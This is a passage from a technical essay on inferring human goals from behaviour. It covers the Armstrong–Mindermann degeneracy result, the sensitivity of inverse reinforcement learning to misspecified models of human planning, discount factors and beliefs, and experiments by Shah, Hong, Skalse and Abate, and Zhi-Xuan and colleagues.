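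Even a small c can matter a lot. In the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit of program length halves a hypothesis's probability. If reversing the signs takes ten extra bits, Alice's actual goal starts out about a thousand times as probable as its opposite. In a language that treats minimising as more basic than maximising, the odds could favour the opposite goal. Her behaviour would never shift these odds, because both hypotheses predict the same policy. The learner's conclusion about whether she likes the bakery would therefore depend on the choice of programming language.

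Occam's razor favours a degenerate pair over a sensible one only if the sensible pair is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, but nobody can define "sensible" precisely enough to prove it. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible pair would have to specify the size of such distortions in every situation. People also disagree about which choices are rational. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people a well-known puzzle about gambles in 1974, the participants gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Thinkers have sought a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without success, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign, but not proof, of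 the difficulty.

This evidence shows that a sensible pair would be complex, but Alice's policy is complex too. If her brain contains something like a goal and a planner, the shortest program that produces her behaviour may run that planner on that goal. The degenerate pairs contain the policy, so they would then also contain the sensible pair and be slightly longer than it. Armstrong and Mindermann anticipate this objection and argue that a sensible pair contains information the policy lacks, namely which of Alice's actions are mistakes. That is true, but a program can contain this extra information and still be no longer than the shortest program that produces the policy. The conjecture is therefore open, though the problem of reversed signs doesn't depend on it.

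A system that acts for Alice depends on how her behaviour is divided between a planner and a reward function, because it pursues her reward function and tries to improve on her planner. The argument would also apply to physics, so it might seem to prove too much, but the division between laws and initial conditions doesn't affect a physicist's predictions. A physicist could explain every event in the universe with empty initial conditions and a "law" that lists the events, and would predict those events just as well as with any other division.

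Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of complexity. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, because it runs as fast as the policy. They sketch a proof that the same holds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs if planners have access to the source code of reward functions. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone favours the zero reward. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a hybrid that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in others could still meet the requirement.

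### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what counts as a person's goal or mistake, and that no amount of behaviour can establish these assumptions. They compare this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. Examples of normative assumptions are "people usually do roughly what serves their goals" and "when Alice sincerely regrets a lunch, the lunch was a mistake".

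Asking Alice about her goals doesn't remove the need for such assumptions, because her answers are behaviour too. Christiano's table already includes those answers, and an indifferent planner can output them as easily as it outputs her choice of lunch. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that something as trivial as the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* explains why prediction can't replace such assumptions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended treating people and some machines as if they had beliefs and desires because this helps predict their behaviour. A system that ascribes preferences to Alice in order to satisfy them has a different purpose, and preferences that predict her behaviour well can still be the wrong ones to satisfy.

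Another possible source of evidence is how a person arrives at an action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a full house, whose opponent has been playing very confidently but can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of cards. She calls, which ends the hand. She might have called because she wants money and, judging by the cards, expects to win. Or she might be in love with her opponent, want to flatter him by letting him win and, judging by his confidence, expect to lose. Opposite goals would then lead to the same action. Inspecting her reasoning would show whether she was judging by the cards or by his confidence, but the observer would need to know which parts of her brain represented each, and nobody has labelled those parts.

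### An attempt to learn the mistakes from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a learner can make only weak assumptions about the planner and learn the planner itself. In its example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Treating the missed deadline as random error doesn't show whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

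Shah and colleagues simulated demonstrators whose true reward function they knew. The demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator planned optimally and five had systematic biases, such as seeing only nearby rewards or underestimating the risk of slipping. Six more were noisy versions of these. The learner's model of how a demonstrator plans was a neural network that took a map and a reward function and output a policy. The researchers could adjust the network to fit known rewards, or hold it fixed and adjust the rewards until its output matched the demonstrator's behaviour.

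They assumed throughout that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. This leaves the reversed signs in place, because optimal behaviour also fits a demonstrator who tries to minimise the opposite reward. They therefore added one of two further assumptions:

- **Some rewards are known.** The learner fitted the planner to 7,000 demonstrations with known reward functions, then inferred the rewards for another 1,000.
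- **The demonstrator is close to optimal.** The learner first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations.

To score each method, the researchers planned optimally with the inferred reward function and measured what share of the maximum true reward the resulting plan earned. They also tested how often the fitted planner and reward function together predicted the demonstrator's next action with the walls in new positions. The percentages below are from Shah and colleagues' full results.

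| Method | True reward earned, average over 12 demonstrators | True reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimal planning | 67.0 | 87.3 | 61.3 |
| Network trained to assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Learned planner, starting close to optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 63.6 |
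| Learned planner, neither further assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
| Exact planning algorithm instead of a network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 25.7 |

The learner that made neither further assumption predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions better than any other method, yet the reward function it inferred was almost worthless. Its planner and reward function probably fitted each other so closely that they predicted well together, while the reward function was of little use with any other planner. The exact algorithm inferred the most useful reward function but made the worst predictions. Accuracy is an imperfect measure here because several actions are often equally good. Still, choosing the most accurate of these methods would have meant choosing the one that recovered almost none of the goal.

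Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the demonstrator's biases helped, but that the loss from replacing exact planning with a neural network "dwarfed" the benefit. Their averages support a weaker conclusion, because learning the planner raised the reward by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with assuming Boltzmann rationality, while using the network lowered it by about 10 to 11 points when the demonstrator was optimal. The exact algorithm also did well with most of the biased demonstrators, but its reward was under 9% with two of the noisy ones. Its advantage depended on having a roughly correct model of how the demonstrator made mistakes.

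The experiment used simulated demonstrators and no human data, and the method would be harder to apply to people. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Knowing some of the rewards is also much easier in a simulation, where the researchers choose them. With a real person, someone would have to state what the person wanted in the training tasks, which would be a normative assumption.

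Some later work gives the learner a model of the person's mistakes in advance. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole, with two rewards within reach whose sizes the learner doesn't know. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the learner finds out nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so a learner that knows the person is an optimist can infer from this mistake which reward the person prefers.

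*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers what a person intends in a robot task from a few demonstrations by inverting a planner with limited rationality. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) reports that recent methods either fix the rationality parameter β or estimate it together with the reward. Its own method asks people to demonstrate again while attending to particular features, then assigns a high β to those features and a low β to the rest. This assignment is a reasonable guess about attention, but it comes from the programmers. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) likewise requires the learner to know the true relationship between policy and reward beforehand.

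### How people infer one another's goals

People infer goals from behaviour every day, apparently with some success. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) studied how they do it. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through simple mazes containing three marked goals, A, B and C. The animation paused at various points, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The paper compared these ratings with the inferences of a model that assumes Boltzmann-rational planning and applies Bayes' rule, much as inverse reinforcement learning does.

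The ratings showed that people considered what the dot could have done instead. When it walked round a wall with a gap in it, people thought B was less likely to be its goal, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The best version of the model, in which the dot occasionally changes its goal, had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings. A crude rule that used only the latest step reached 0.96, so the high correlation is weak evidence for inverse planning. Better evidence comes from paths where the latest step was ambiguous. There, people relied on the earlier part of the path, which only the model used. In a second experiment, 16 participants saw longer paths and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The correlation was 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the crude rule.

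These experiments measured how people judge goals, but didn't test whether those judgements are right about real people. The researchers also told participants that the dots were aliens moving towards goals, and marked the possible goals on the screen. Participants were therefore given much of the information that Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour can't establish.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes. Their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so they infer that people must share normative assumptions not learned from observation alone. Experiments cited by Baker and colleagues fit this idea. Babies of six to twelve months expected a moving shape to keep taking the most efficient route to its goal after the obstacles had changed.

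If people share such assumptions, engineers could try to identify them and build them into a learner. The learner would then judge Alice roughly as other people do, including where they misjudge her. Its judgments would also depend on whose assumptions the engineers chose. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

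### How far a few assumptions might go

A learner may not need a separate assumption for everything a person values. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2023) notes that people care about far more than their actions can ever show. He argues that some values are rationally generated from others, so a system could infer new values from those it already knows. For example, if Alice wants quiet cafés because she reads over lunch, she will probably also want good light, even though she has never had to choose between a bright café and a dim one.

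This would let a learner derive many more values from a few correctly inferred ones, but it doesn't give the learner a way to obtain the first few. A system that began with the degenerate goal of buying fast food at noon for its own sake would derive further goals from that. The claim that people's values fit together rationally is also an assumption about their planners, and it would mislead a learner about someone whose values conflict.

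Christiano accepts that goal inference already works in domains so narrow that people behave almost rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. His example is driving. Almost everyone would agree that a driver who misses the motorway exit has made a mistake, and random noise describes such slips tolerably well. Christiano doubts that the same approach can work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. A resident who votes against a new tram line may have misjudged the traffic, or may prefer a quiet street.

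## Errors in the assumed link from goals to actions

Random noise describes some mistakes fairly well, such as missing a motorway exit, but people also repeat the same mistake day after day. Steinhardt and Evans use procrastination to show what a learner infers from such a pattern. In their example, Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can either work, with a penalty of 1 for tedium, or wait, with no penalty. Working earns her a reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay, but she can't earn it after the ninth day. The learner knows the penalty for working and has to infer R from her choices. Alice waits for eight days and works on the ninth.

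A fully rational person would never behave like this. If R is above 1, the paper is worth writing, and because waiting can only leave Alice slightly worse off, she should write it on the first day. If R is below 1, she should never write it. Steinhardt and Evans ran a learner that assumes Alice is rational apart from random noise of unknown strength. After Alice had waited six days, the learner assigned a very high probability to R being below 1, meaning that she didn't care about the paper. When she did the work on the last day, its estimate of R jumped back to roughly where it had started. The learner could fit the whole sequence only by treating her choices as very noisy, and very noisy choices contain almost no information about what she wants.

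Steinhardt and Evans compared this learner with one that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures her impatience, so a one-day delay matters more to her now than a month from now. Suppose k is 1, R is 2.4 and the reward arrives the day after the work. Ignoring the tiny penalty for delay, working today is worth −1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2 to Alice. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3, so she puts it off, and she makes the same choice each morning until the ninth day, when she can't put it off any longer. She works then because 0.2 is better than nothing, so she finishes the paper at the last moment even though its reward is more than twice the effort.

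The learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring. It did better than the other learner, which had the same record of her behaviour, because the researchers had included the right kind of mistake among its possibilities. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they could not have derived that assumption from the record alone.

A learner can also settle on a wrong goal because that goal predicts almost all of the person's actions. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the actions correctly. A learner that infers the real goal could predict all of them, but minor errors in its model of how the tasks lead to the goal could bring its accuracy below 99%, and the wrong goal would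 then fit the behaviour better.

Scoring the learners by likelihood doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose the first learner gives the boring task a 99% chance every day. Its likelihood for the full record is 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037. Suppose the second has the right goal but slightly underestimates how predictably the person pursues it, and gives each day's actual action a 94% chance. Its likelihood is 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0021, so maximum likelihood selects the first learner, which wrongly infers that the person's goal is to enjoy boring tasks.

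In practice, the details of how someone studies might show that they are working towards an exam, which would favour the right goal. Steinhardt and Evans think this objection is reasonable, but they cite the history of language modelling as a warning. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet the models that best predicted the next word at the time treated language as a plain sequence of words. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what happens on day 100, and concentrating on getting those right.

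Long plans are also hard to find in the data that companies collect, which mostly consist of short snapshots of many people. Steinhardt and Evans compare this with election polls that question different people each time. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points, such polls can't show whether 2% of voters switched to her or 6% switched to her and 4% switched away. Some companies follow the same people for years, but only online. Their records may show a student reading course notes most days but not the exam and internship that the reading was for.

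### When the model is only slightly wrong

Both of these learners relied on a model of the person that was wrong in an important way. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied whether a nearly correct model of behaviour leads to a nearly correct inferred goal, and proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one.

If a goal is described by a list of numbers, such as the weights on features, the error in the inferred goal can be measured by the squared distance between the true numbers and the inferred ones. The error in the behavioural model can be measured by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's actual policy. This divergence is zero when the model and the policy give every action the same probability, and it is large when the model gives a low probability to something the person often does.

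A discouraging theorem applies to actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any behavioural model, any record of actions and any limit on divergence from the model, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that limit in every state and whose most probable actions are the recorded ones. Yet the squared error in the goal inferred for this person is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate goals.

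Suppose Alice pours milk into her coffee, anything from none to a full cup. She likes very little milk, and the behavioural model describes her well except within a range one ten-thousandth of a cup wide, near the top. There, she is a hundred times as likely to stop at any given amount as she is on average. Only about 1% of her pours end in that range, so the model's error is small. But if the record consists of one such pour, the learner will conclude that she likes a lot of milk. Hong and colleagues consider this kind of failure unlikely in practice, because the model would have to be wrong about exactly the actions that were recorded. Such a record would also misrepresent Alice, since she hardly ever pours a similar amount.

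The encouraging theorem requires both the person's policy and the assumed model to be strongly log-concave. This means that when the logarithm of an action's probability is plotted against one of the numbers that describe the goal, the curve bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Once the curve starts to fall, it cannot rise again. In Hong and colleagues' example, increasing the reward for chocolate will never make someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla.

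This condition fails in some simple navigation problems, although it seems natural. Suppose one street leads to a bakery worth θ to Alice and a fast-food place worth 10 − θ, while another leads to a café that is always worth 6. Alice should take the first street for the fast food when θ is below 4 and for the bakery when θ is above 6. In between, she should go to the café. As θ rises, her probability of taking the first street falls and then rises, which violates the condition.

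When the condition holds, Hong and colleagues prove that

average squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The average on the left is over the records the person might produce, and the average on the right is over the states she visits. As the behavioural model improves, the limit on the squared error shrinks in proportion to the divergence, so halving the limit on the error itself requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

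Alice's choice between fast food and the bakery satisfies the condition. Suppose β is 1 and her true difference in reward is 1.10, so the Boltzmann model predicts that she chooses fast food 75% of the time. A habit that the model leaves out raises the actual rate to 80%. The learner then infers a difference of ln 4, or about 1.39, and the squared error is about 0.08. The divergence is 0.007. If no candidate has a difference above 1.39, c is about 0.13 and the theorem limits the squared error to 0.11, which is close to the actual error. If the candidates include preferences so strong that Alice would choose fast food 99% of the time, c falls below 0.01 and the limit rises above 1.4, although the actual error hasn't changed. The curve is almost flat where a choice is nearly certain, so the theorem is much less informative when the learner has to consider very consistent people.

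Hong and colleagues also derive upper limits on the divergence for two biases: misjudging where actions lead and caring too little about the future. Both limits shrink in proportion to the bias, but they can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, a true discount factor of 0.97 and an assumed one of 0.98, the limit is 500. The divergence in the lunch example was 0.007.

### Tests with simulated and human players

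Experiments by Hong and colleagues give more direct evidence about ordinary biases. In the first set, simulated demonstrators crossed an 8-by-4 grid towards a goal square worth 3. They could fall into lava or stop at a nearer square worth 1, and on 30% of their moves they slipped in a direction they hadn't chosen. The learner had to infer which of 64 values between 1 and 4 the goal square had. Some demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping, so they headed for the goal when the nearer square was the safer choice. Others used a discount factor below the correct 0.98, so they settled for the nearer square. The learner assumed they were all noisily optimal.

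The second set used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown goal was the pad's horizontal position, with 32 candidates, and each test used 10,000 recorded observations. Some demonstrators misjudged how strongly the engines would push the spacecraft sideways. Others had stopped training early, to represent people still learning the game. In both sets, the error in the inferred goal was small when the divergence was small, and it grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

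Ten people played a simplified version of Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad was off-centre. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the players and treated it as the true human policy. They started the learner with a near-optimal model of the player and mixed in more and more of the human policy. The learner inferred the pad's position more accurately as the model approached the human policy.

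This supports the view that better models of people lead to better inferences about their goals, but the tests were favourable to it. The unknown goal was always a single number. In the human test, the researchers improved the model by mixing in the policy it was supposed to match. A programmer trying to improve a model of people does not have that policy, and may correct one bias while leaving another that used to offset it.

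### Why small errors can still be dangerous

Skalse and Abate also studied small errors in the behavioural model, and concluded that inverse reinforcement learning is highly sensitive to them. They object, among other things, to Hong and colleagues' use of ordinary distance to measure error in a goal. Suppose one reward function gives fast food 0.01 and the bakery −0.01, and another reverses these values. The two functions are very close together but lead to opposite choices of lunch. Multiplying the first function by 1,000 produces a function that is far from the original but leads to the same choices.

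They instead use the STARC distance, which ignores differences between reward functions that don't affect how they rank policies. To calculate it, they first remove potential shaping and redistribution over next states from each reward function, leaving the smallest function that differs from the original only in those ways. They then rescale both results to length 1 and take half the ordinary distance between them. The STARC distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions have a distance near 0.5. For Alice's lunches, the distance is 0 between any two reward functions that favour the same place and 1 between any two that favour different places.

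A small STARC distance also limits how much Alice can lose when a system improves a policy according to the inferred reward function. Her largest possible loss, as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies for her, is at most a constant times the distance. It is also at least another constant times the distance, so if the distance is large, some change that looks like an improvement would leave her much worse off.

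Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor for Alice cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5. The result applies to the standard behavioural models, including Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. In practice, programmers often have no good way to find out a person's discount factor, and published estimates vary widely.

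A case with three places shows how an arbitrarily small error can do this. Suppose Alice can walk straight to her office or go through the market square first. Entering the square is worth 1 to her, and the other walks are worth nothing. Her discount factor is 0.89, but the learner assumes 0.90. With β at 1, her behaviour shows that going through the square is worth 1 more than going straight. The learner therefore looks for a reward r₁ for entering the square and a reward r₂ for walking on to the office such that

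r₁ + 0.90 × r₂ = 1

The true rewards, 1 and 0, satisfy this equation. So do −179 and 200, because −179 + 0.9 × 200 = 1. The second pair is the true one with potential shaping added, and the learner can't tell the two apart. But at Alice's actual discount factor of 0.89, the second pair makes the detour worth −179 + 0.89 × 200 = −1, so a system that plans with that factor will keep her out of the square. If the learner's discount factor were off by only 0.001, rewards of −1,799 and 2,000 would have the same effect.

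A system that plans on the same streets with the same wrong discount factor of 0.90 would still send Alice through the square, because the errors in the discount factor and the reward function cancel. If someone later corrects the discount factor without refitting the rewards, the errors no longer cancel, so improving one part of the system can make its behaviour worse.

The same applies to errors in the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery floor on which a step to the right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these results, and another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both give an average reward of 1 per step, so someone with either goal would keep stepping right. On a firm floor, where every step goes straight, only someone with the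 first goal would step right. A learner that wrongly assumes the floor is firm will therefore infer that the person's goal rewards moving straight right, even if the person has the second goal.

Skalse and Abate also consider any small change to the observed policy, including errors from estimating it from a limited record. If a behavioural model is continuous, meaning that slightly different rewards produce slightly different behaviour, then no limit on these changes, however small, guarantees a STARC distance below 1. The simplest reason is that someone who barely prefers fast food behaves almost exactly like someone who barely prefers the bakery. Confusing these two people would do little harm to either. But excluding very small reward functions doesn't remove the problem, because shaping can make the numbers in a reward function large even when the preference it represents is very weak.

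### Errors that do little damage

Errors in β, the noise level, are much less serious, because they only rescale the inferred reward function and the STARC distance does not depend on scale. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proved that this remains true even if Alice's β depends on her goal, for example if she is more careful when she wants something badly. Errors in β are the only errors in the Boltzmann model that always preserve the full ranking of policies.

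The Boltzmann model tolerates more errors if a system only needs to identify Alice's best policies, not rank the others. Skalse and Abate show that the learner succeeds as long as Alice takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often. For example, the learner would succeed if she chose the best action 90% of the time and picked at random otherwise, even though a Boltzmann-rational person doesn't behave this way. A learner that assumes perfect optimality doesn't tolerate such errors. The Boltzmann learner still needs the correct discount factor and transition probabilities.

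This result explains why random noise adequately models missed motorway exits but not procrastination. Drivers usually take the right exit, so their most common action shows where they want to go. But on each of the first eight days, Alice's most likely action is to wait, which is the wrong one.

### What separates the two analyses

The theorems of Hong and colleagues and of Skalse and Abate are compatible because they start from different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one set of rewards fits the person's behaviour best. This excludes cases such as the market square, where rewards of 1 and 0 and rewards of −179 and 200 fit equally well. They acknowledge that the assumption is strong and say they made it to study errors in the behavioural model separately from ambiguity in the goal. Skalse and Abate reply that most real problems violate it.

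The effect of a given error in the discount factor depends heavily on what the learner has to infer. Suppose the learner knows that a task gives Alice a reward of −1 today and has to infer only the reward she will receive ten days later. Alice is indifferent between doing the task and skipping it. With her discount factor of 0.89, the later reward must be 1/0.89¹⁰, or about 3.21. A learner that assumes 0.90 infers 2.87, which is about 11% too low. The error stays modest because only the later reward is unknown, so the learner can't infer a huge negative reward now and offset it with a huge positive one later.

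The two papers also measure different kinds of failure. Hong and colleagues put an upper limit on the error in the numbers that describe the goal, but not on the harm to the person. They explain that a limit on the harm would require knowing where a system would use the inferred goal, because some environments greatly magnify small errors. Skalse and Abate's measure is tied to harm, but their theorems describe the worst case. A guarantee fails if a learner could confuse even one pair of reward functions, however unlikely it is that a person has one and the learner picks the other.

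Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such pairs in advance could restore some guarantees. Their 2023 paper gives the extreme example of a goal that rewards only one transition. The discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are best, so an error in it does no harm. More realistically, a programmer could design the learner to favour simple reward functions. If people's true reward functions were usually simple, and the model's errors did little damage among simple reward functions, the learner would be right with high probability. But this works only if the person's goal is simple by the programmer's definition.

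Programmers can therefore expect better models of people to produce better goals if they describe the goal with a few numbers, their data determine each number, and something like log-concavity holds. They don't have this assurance if they fit a neural network that can assign any reward to any step. Their training method may favour small rewards and so avoid −179 and 200, but neither paper measured how often this happens. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their theorem when its conditions fail could infer a disastrously wrong goal without noticing. Skalse and Abate recommend examining inferred reward functions carefully, combining behaviour with other sources of data, and developing algorithms that tolerate errors, such as one by Luca Viano and colleagues that tolerates wrong transition probabilities.

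### Modelling how people plan

Other researchers have tried to reduce the error in the behavioural model itself. In the Boltzmann model, Alice knows the best route, but each of her actions is partly random. If she sets out for lunch, realises that she has left her wallet at home and turns back, part of her walk can only be explained as a series of random mistakes. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) places the randomness in the planning instead. In its model, a person plans for a limited time, carries out the resulting partial plan and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens.

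The model represents a person's limited planning as a random number of possible situations that the person examines before acting. The search usually favours situations that seem close to the goal, but it can go wrong. The learner keeps a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. When it observes a new action, it extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action. Unlike the usual Bayesian method, it doesn't have to compute a complete policy for every possible goal in advance.

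In one maze experiment, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. It uses its first key on the nearest door and then can't reach the gem, because it should have collected two other keys first. The learner still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem. A method that assumes people's goals are always achievable can't infer this, because the agent can no longer reach the gem.

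Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method's inferences with those of eight people who watched ten paths through such mazes, including six paths that were inefficient or failed. The correlation with the people's inferences was 0.89 for this method and 0.51 for a Boltzmann-based method. On one path, the agent turned back to fetch a second key, and the people stopped believing that it wanted the yellow gem. The Boltzmann-based method still gave the yellow gem a high probability because it treated turning back as a fairly likely random error.

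These correlations show that the method resembles human judgement, but they don't establish that it is accurate. To test its accuracy, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used records where they knew the goal. With simulated agents in the mazes, their method ranked the right gem first in 74% of cases after a quarter of the path, compared with 44% for the Boltzmann-based method. After three-quarters of the path, the Boltzmann-based method was slightly ahead, with 80% compared with 74%. But it had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers had given it all the paths in advance to make its calculations manageable. Without them, it did no better than chance.

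Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their method on records from five people, whose way of planning nobody had specified. Given the first three-quarters of each record, the method ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the mazes, with three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a block-stacking task, with five. The method thus tolerated some error in its model of planning. But it only had to choose from a short list of goals that included the right one, which is much easier than inferring someone's goal without a list.

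### Mistakes that contain information

A learner with a good model of someone's bias can sometimes learn more from that person than from a rational one. One example is the optimist who walks past a hole towards the larger reward in *Human irrationality*, a 2021 paper by Chan, Critch and Dragan. Procrastination is another. The table shows when Alice would write her paper if she were fully rational and if she were a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, again ignoring the tiny penalty for delay.

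| Reward for the paper | Fully rational | Hyperbolic discounter |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Never | Never |
| Between 1 and 2 | Day 1 | Never |
| Between 2 and 3 | Day 1 | Day 9 |
| Above 3 | Day 1 | Day 1 |

If Alice is rational and writes the paper on day 1, the learner finds out only that the reward is above 1. If she is a hyperbolic discounter and writes it on day 9, the learner can infer that the reward is between 2 and 3, but only if it knows both that she discounts hyperbolically and how impatient she is. If it had the wrong value for her impatience, it would infer the wrong range.

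Inferring goals from comparisons also requires a behavioural model. Suppose an annotator compares two short clips of a robot bringing coffee to Alice. The reward is −1 for each step and +10 for delivering the coffee. In one clip, the robot takes three steps towards her. In the other, it takes three steps in a circle, back to where it started. Both clips end before the delivery, so each has a total reward of −3. The usual model assumes that annotators compare these totals, so it predicts no preference, but most people would probably prefer the clip in which the robot gets closer to Alice.

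Knox and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), proposed that annotators instead compare regret, which is how far each clip falls short of the best the robot could have done. The direct steps have a regret of 0 and the circle has a regret of 3. If annotators judge this way, a learner that assumes they add up rewards can explain their preference only by assigning reward to the steps towards Alice in their own right, which treats a means as part of her goal.

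### People who are still learning

Most behavioural models treat a person's policy as fixed, but people often have to find out what they like or how to get it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries films of many genres before discovering that she enjoys thrillers most. A recommendation system has to infer her preferences while she is still exploring, and it records which films she chooses but not how much she enjoys them.

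What the system can infer depends on how she learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that her average shortfall, compared with always choosing the best genre, shrinks towards zero. If the system always recommends the genre she chose last, its total shortfall is then at most slightly larger than hers, because it follows her choices one step behind. But no method can guarantee that the system will learn how much she likes each genre, however long it watches. Once she has settled on thrillers, the system can no longer tell from her choices whether she finds comedies nearly as good or can't stand them.

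The system can recover more if she keeps choosing with Boltzmann noise while her estimates of the rewards become accurate quickly enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose calculating the rewards from how often she has chosen each genre over the whole period, much as the learner did with Alice's lunches. Her early, poorly informed choices count for less as the record grows. The researchers prove a guarantee for the error in the inferred rewards if the system knows β and fixes the sum of the rewards, which her behaviour can't determine. They conjecture, but have not proved, that some method has a similar guarantee for how closely the inferred rewards reproduce the behaviour she eventually settles into. These results all assume that her mistakes fade with experience, so they don't apply to a lasting bias such as Alice's habit of putting off papers.

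## Errors about what the person believes and can do

People choose based on what they believe about their situation, which may differ from what the learner has on record. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed can't conclude that they wanted a drink, so it infers some other goal, such as going for a walk. This can happen even if the learner is right about how people plan and make mistakes, because a sensible plan based on a false belief can look like a sensible plan for a different goal.

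Alice's twelve lunches, nine at the fast-food place and three at the bakery, show how much a false belief can matter when inferring what someone wants. Suppose the street to the bakery was closed on eight of those days. Alice could still have reached it through an unlocked building, and the phone's map included that route, but she thought the building was locked. On those eight days she ate fast food because she believed it was the only lunch she could reach. On the other four days she knew she could go to either place, and she went to the bakery three times.

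The original fit, which put fast food ahead by ln 3, assumed that she saw both options every day. The correct fit ignores the eight days when the street was closed. If a person sees only one option, the Boltzmann formula gives it a probability of 1 under every reward function, so taking it is no evidence of what she likes. That leaves three bakery lunches and one fast-food lunch:

β × [r(bakery) − r(fast food)] = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

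The inferred preference is exactly as strong as before, but it is now for the bakery.

Four lunches are weak evidence, so the rough 95% interval for this figure is wide, from −1.2 to 3.4. More lunches would help only if the method accounts for what Alice believed. With 120 lunches in the same proportions, a method that does so would give an interval from 0.4 to 1.8 in favour of the bakery. The original method would give even stronger support to the wrong conclusion that she preferred fast food.

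The learner's data may show only that Alice went to the bakery for a quarter of her lunches, and not on which days she thought it was out of reach. She may have thought the bakery was an option every day and picked it 25% of the time. Or she may have thought it was an option on half the days and picked it on half of those, or on a third of the days and picked it on 75% of those. These explanations all predict the same share of bakery lunches, so a longer record of where she ate would not help the learner tell them apart.

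A list of the days when the street was closed would help, because she never went to the bakery on those days. Even then, the learner couldn't tell whether she doesn't know about the passage or knows about it and dislikes using it. Either way, a system ordering lunch for her in another city should choose the bakery. But a system helping her at home has to distinguish the two explanations, because telling her about the passage is useful only if she doesn't know about it. The learner could find out by telling her and watching where she goes the next time the street is closed.

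### Shortcuts that people don't notice

The story of Alice and the unlocked building is adapted from Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They use the idea of a construal, the simplified version of a situation that a person actually plans with. People leave things out of their construals to save effort, and sometimes leave out something important. Rane and colleagues propose inferring the reward function r and the construal c together:

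P(r, c | record) ∝ P(r, c) × P(a₁ | s₁, r, c) × P(a₂ | s₂, r, c) × …
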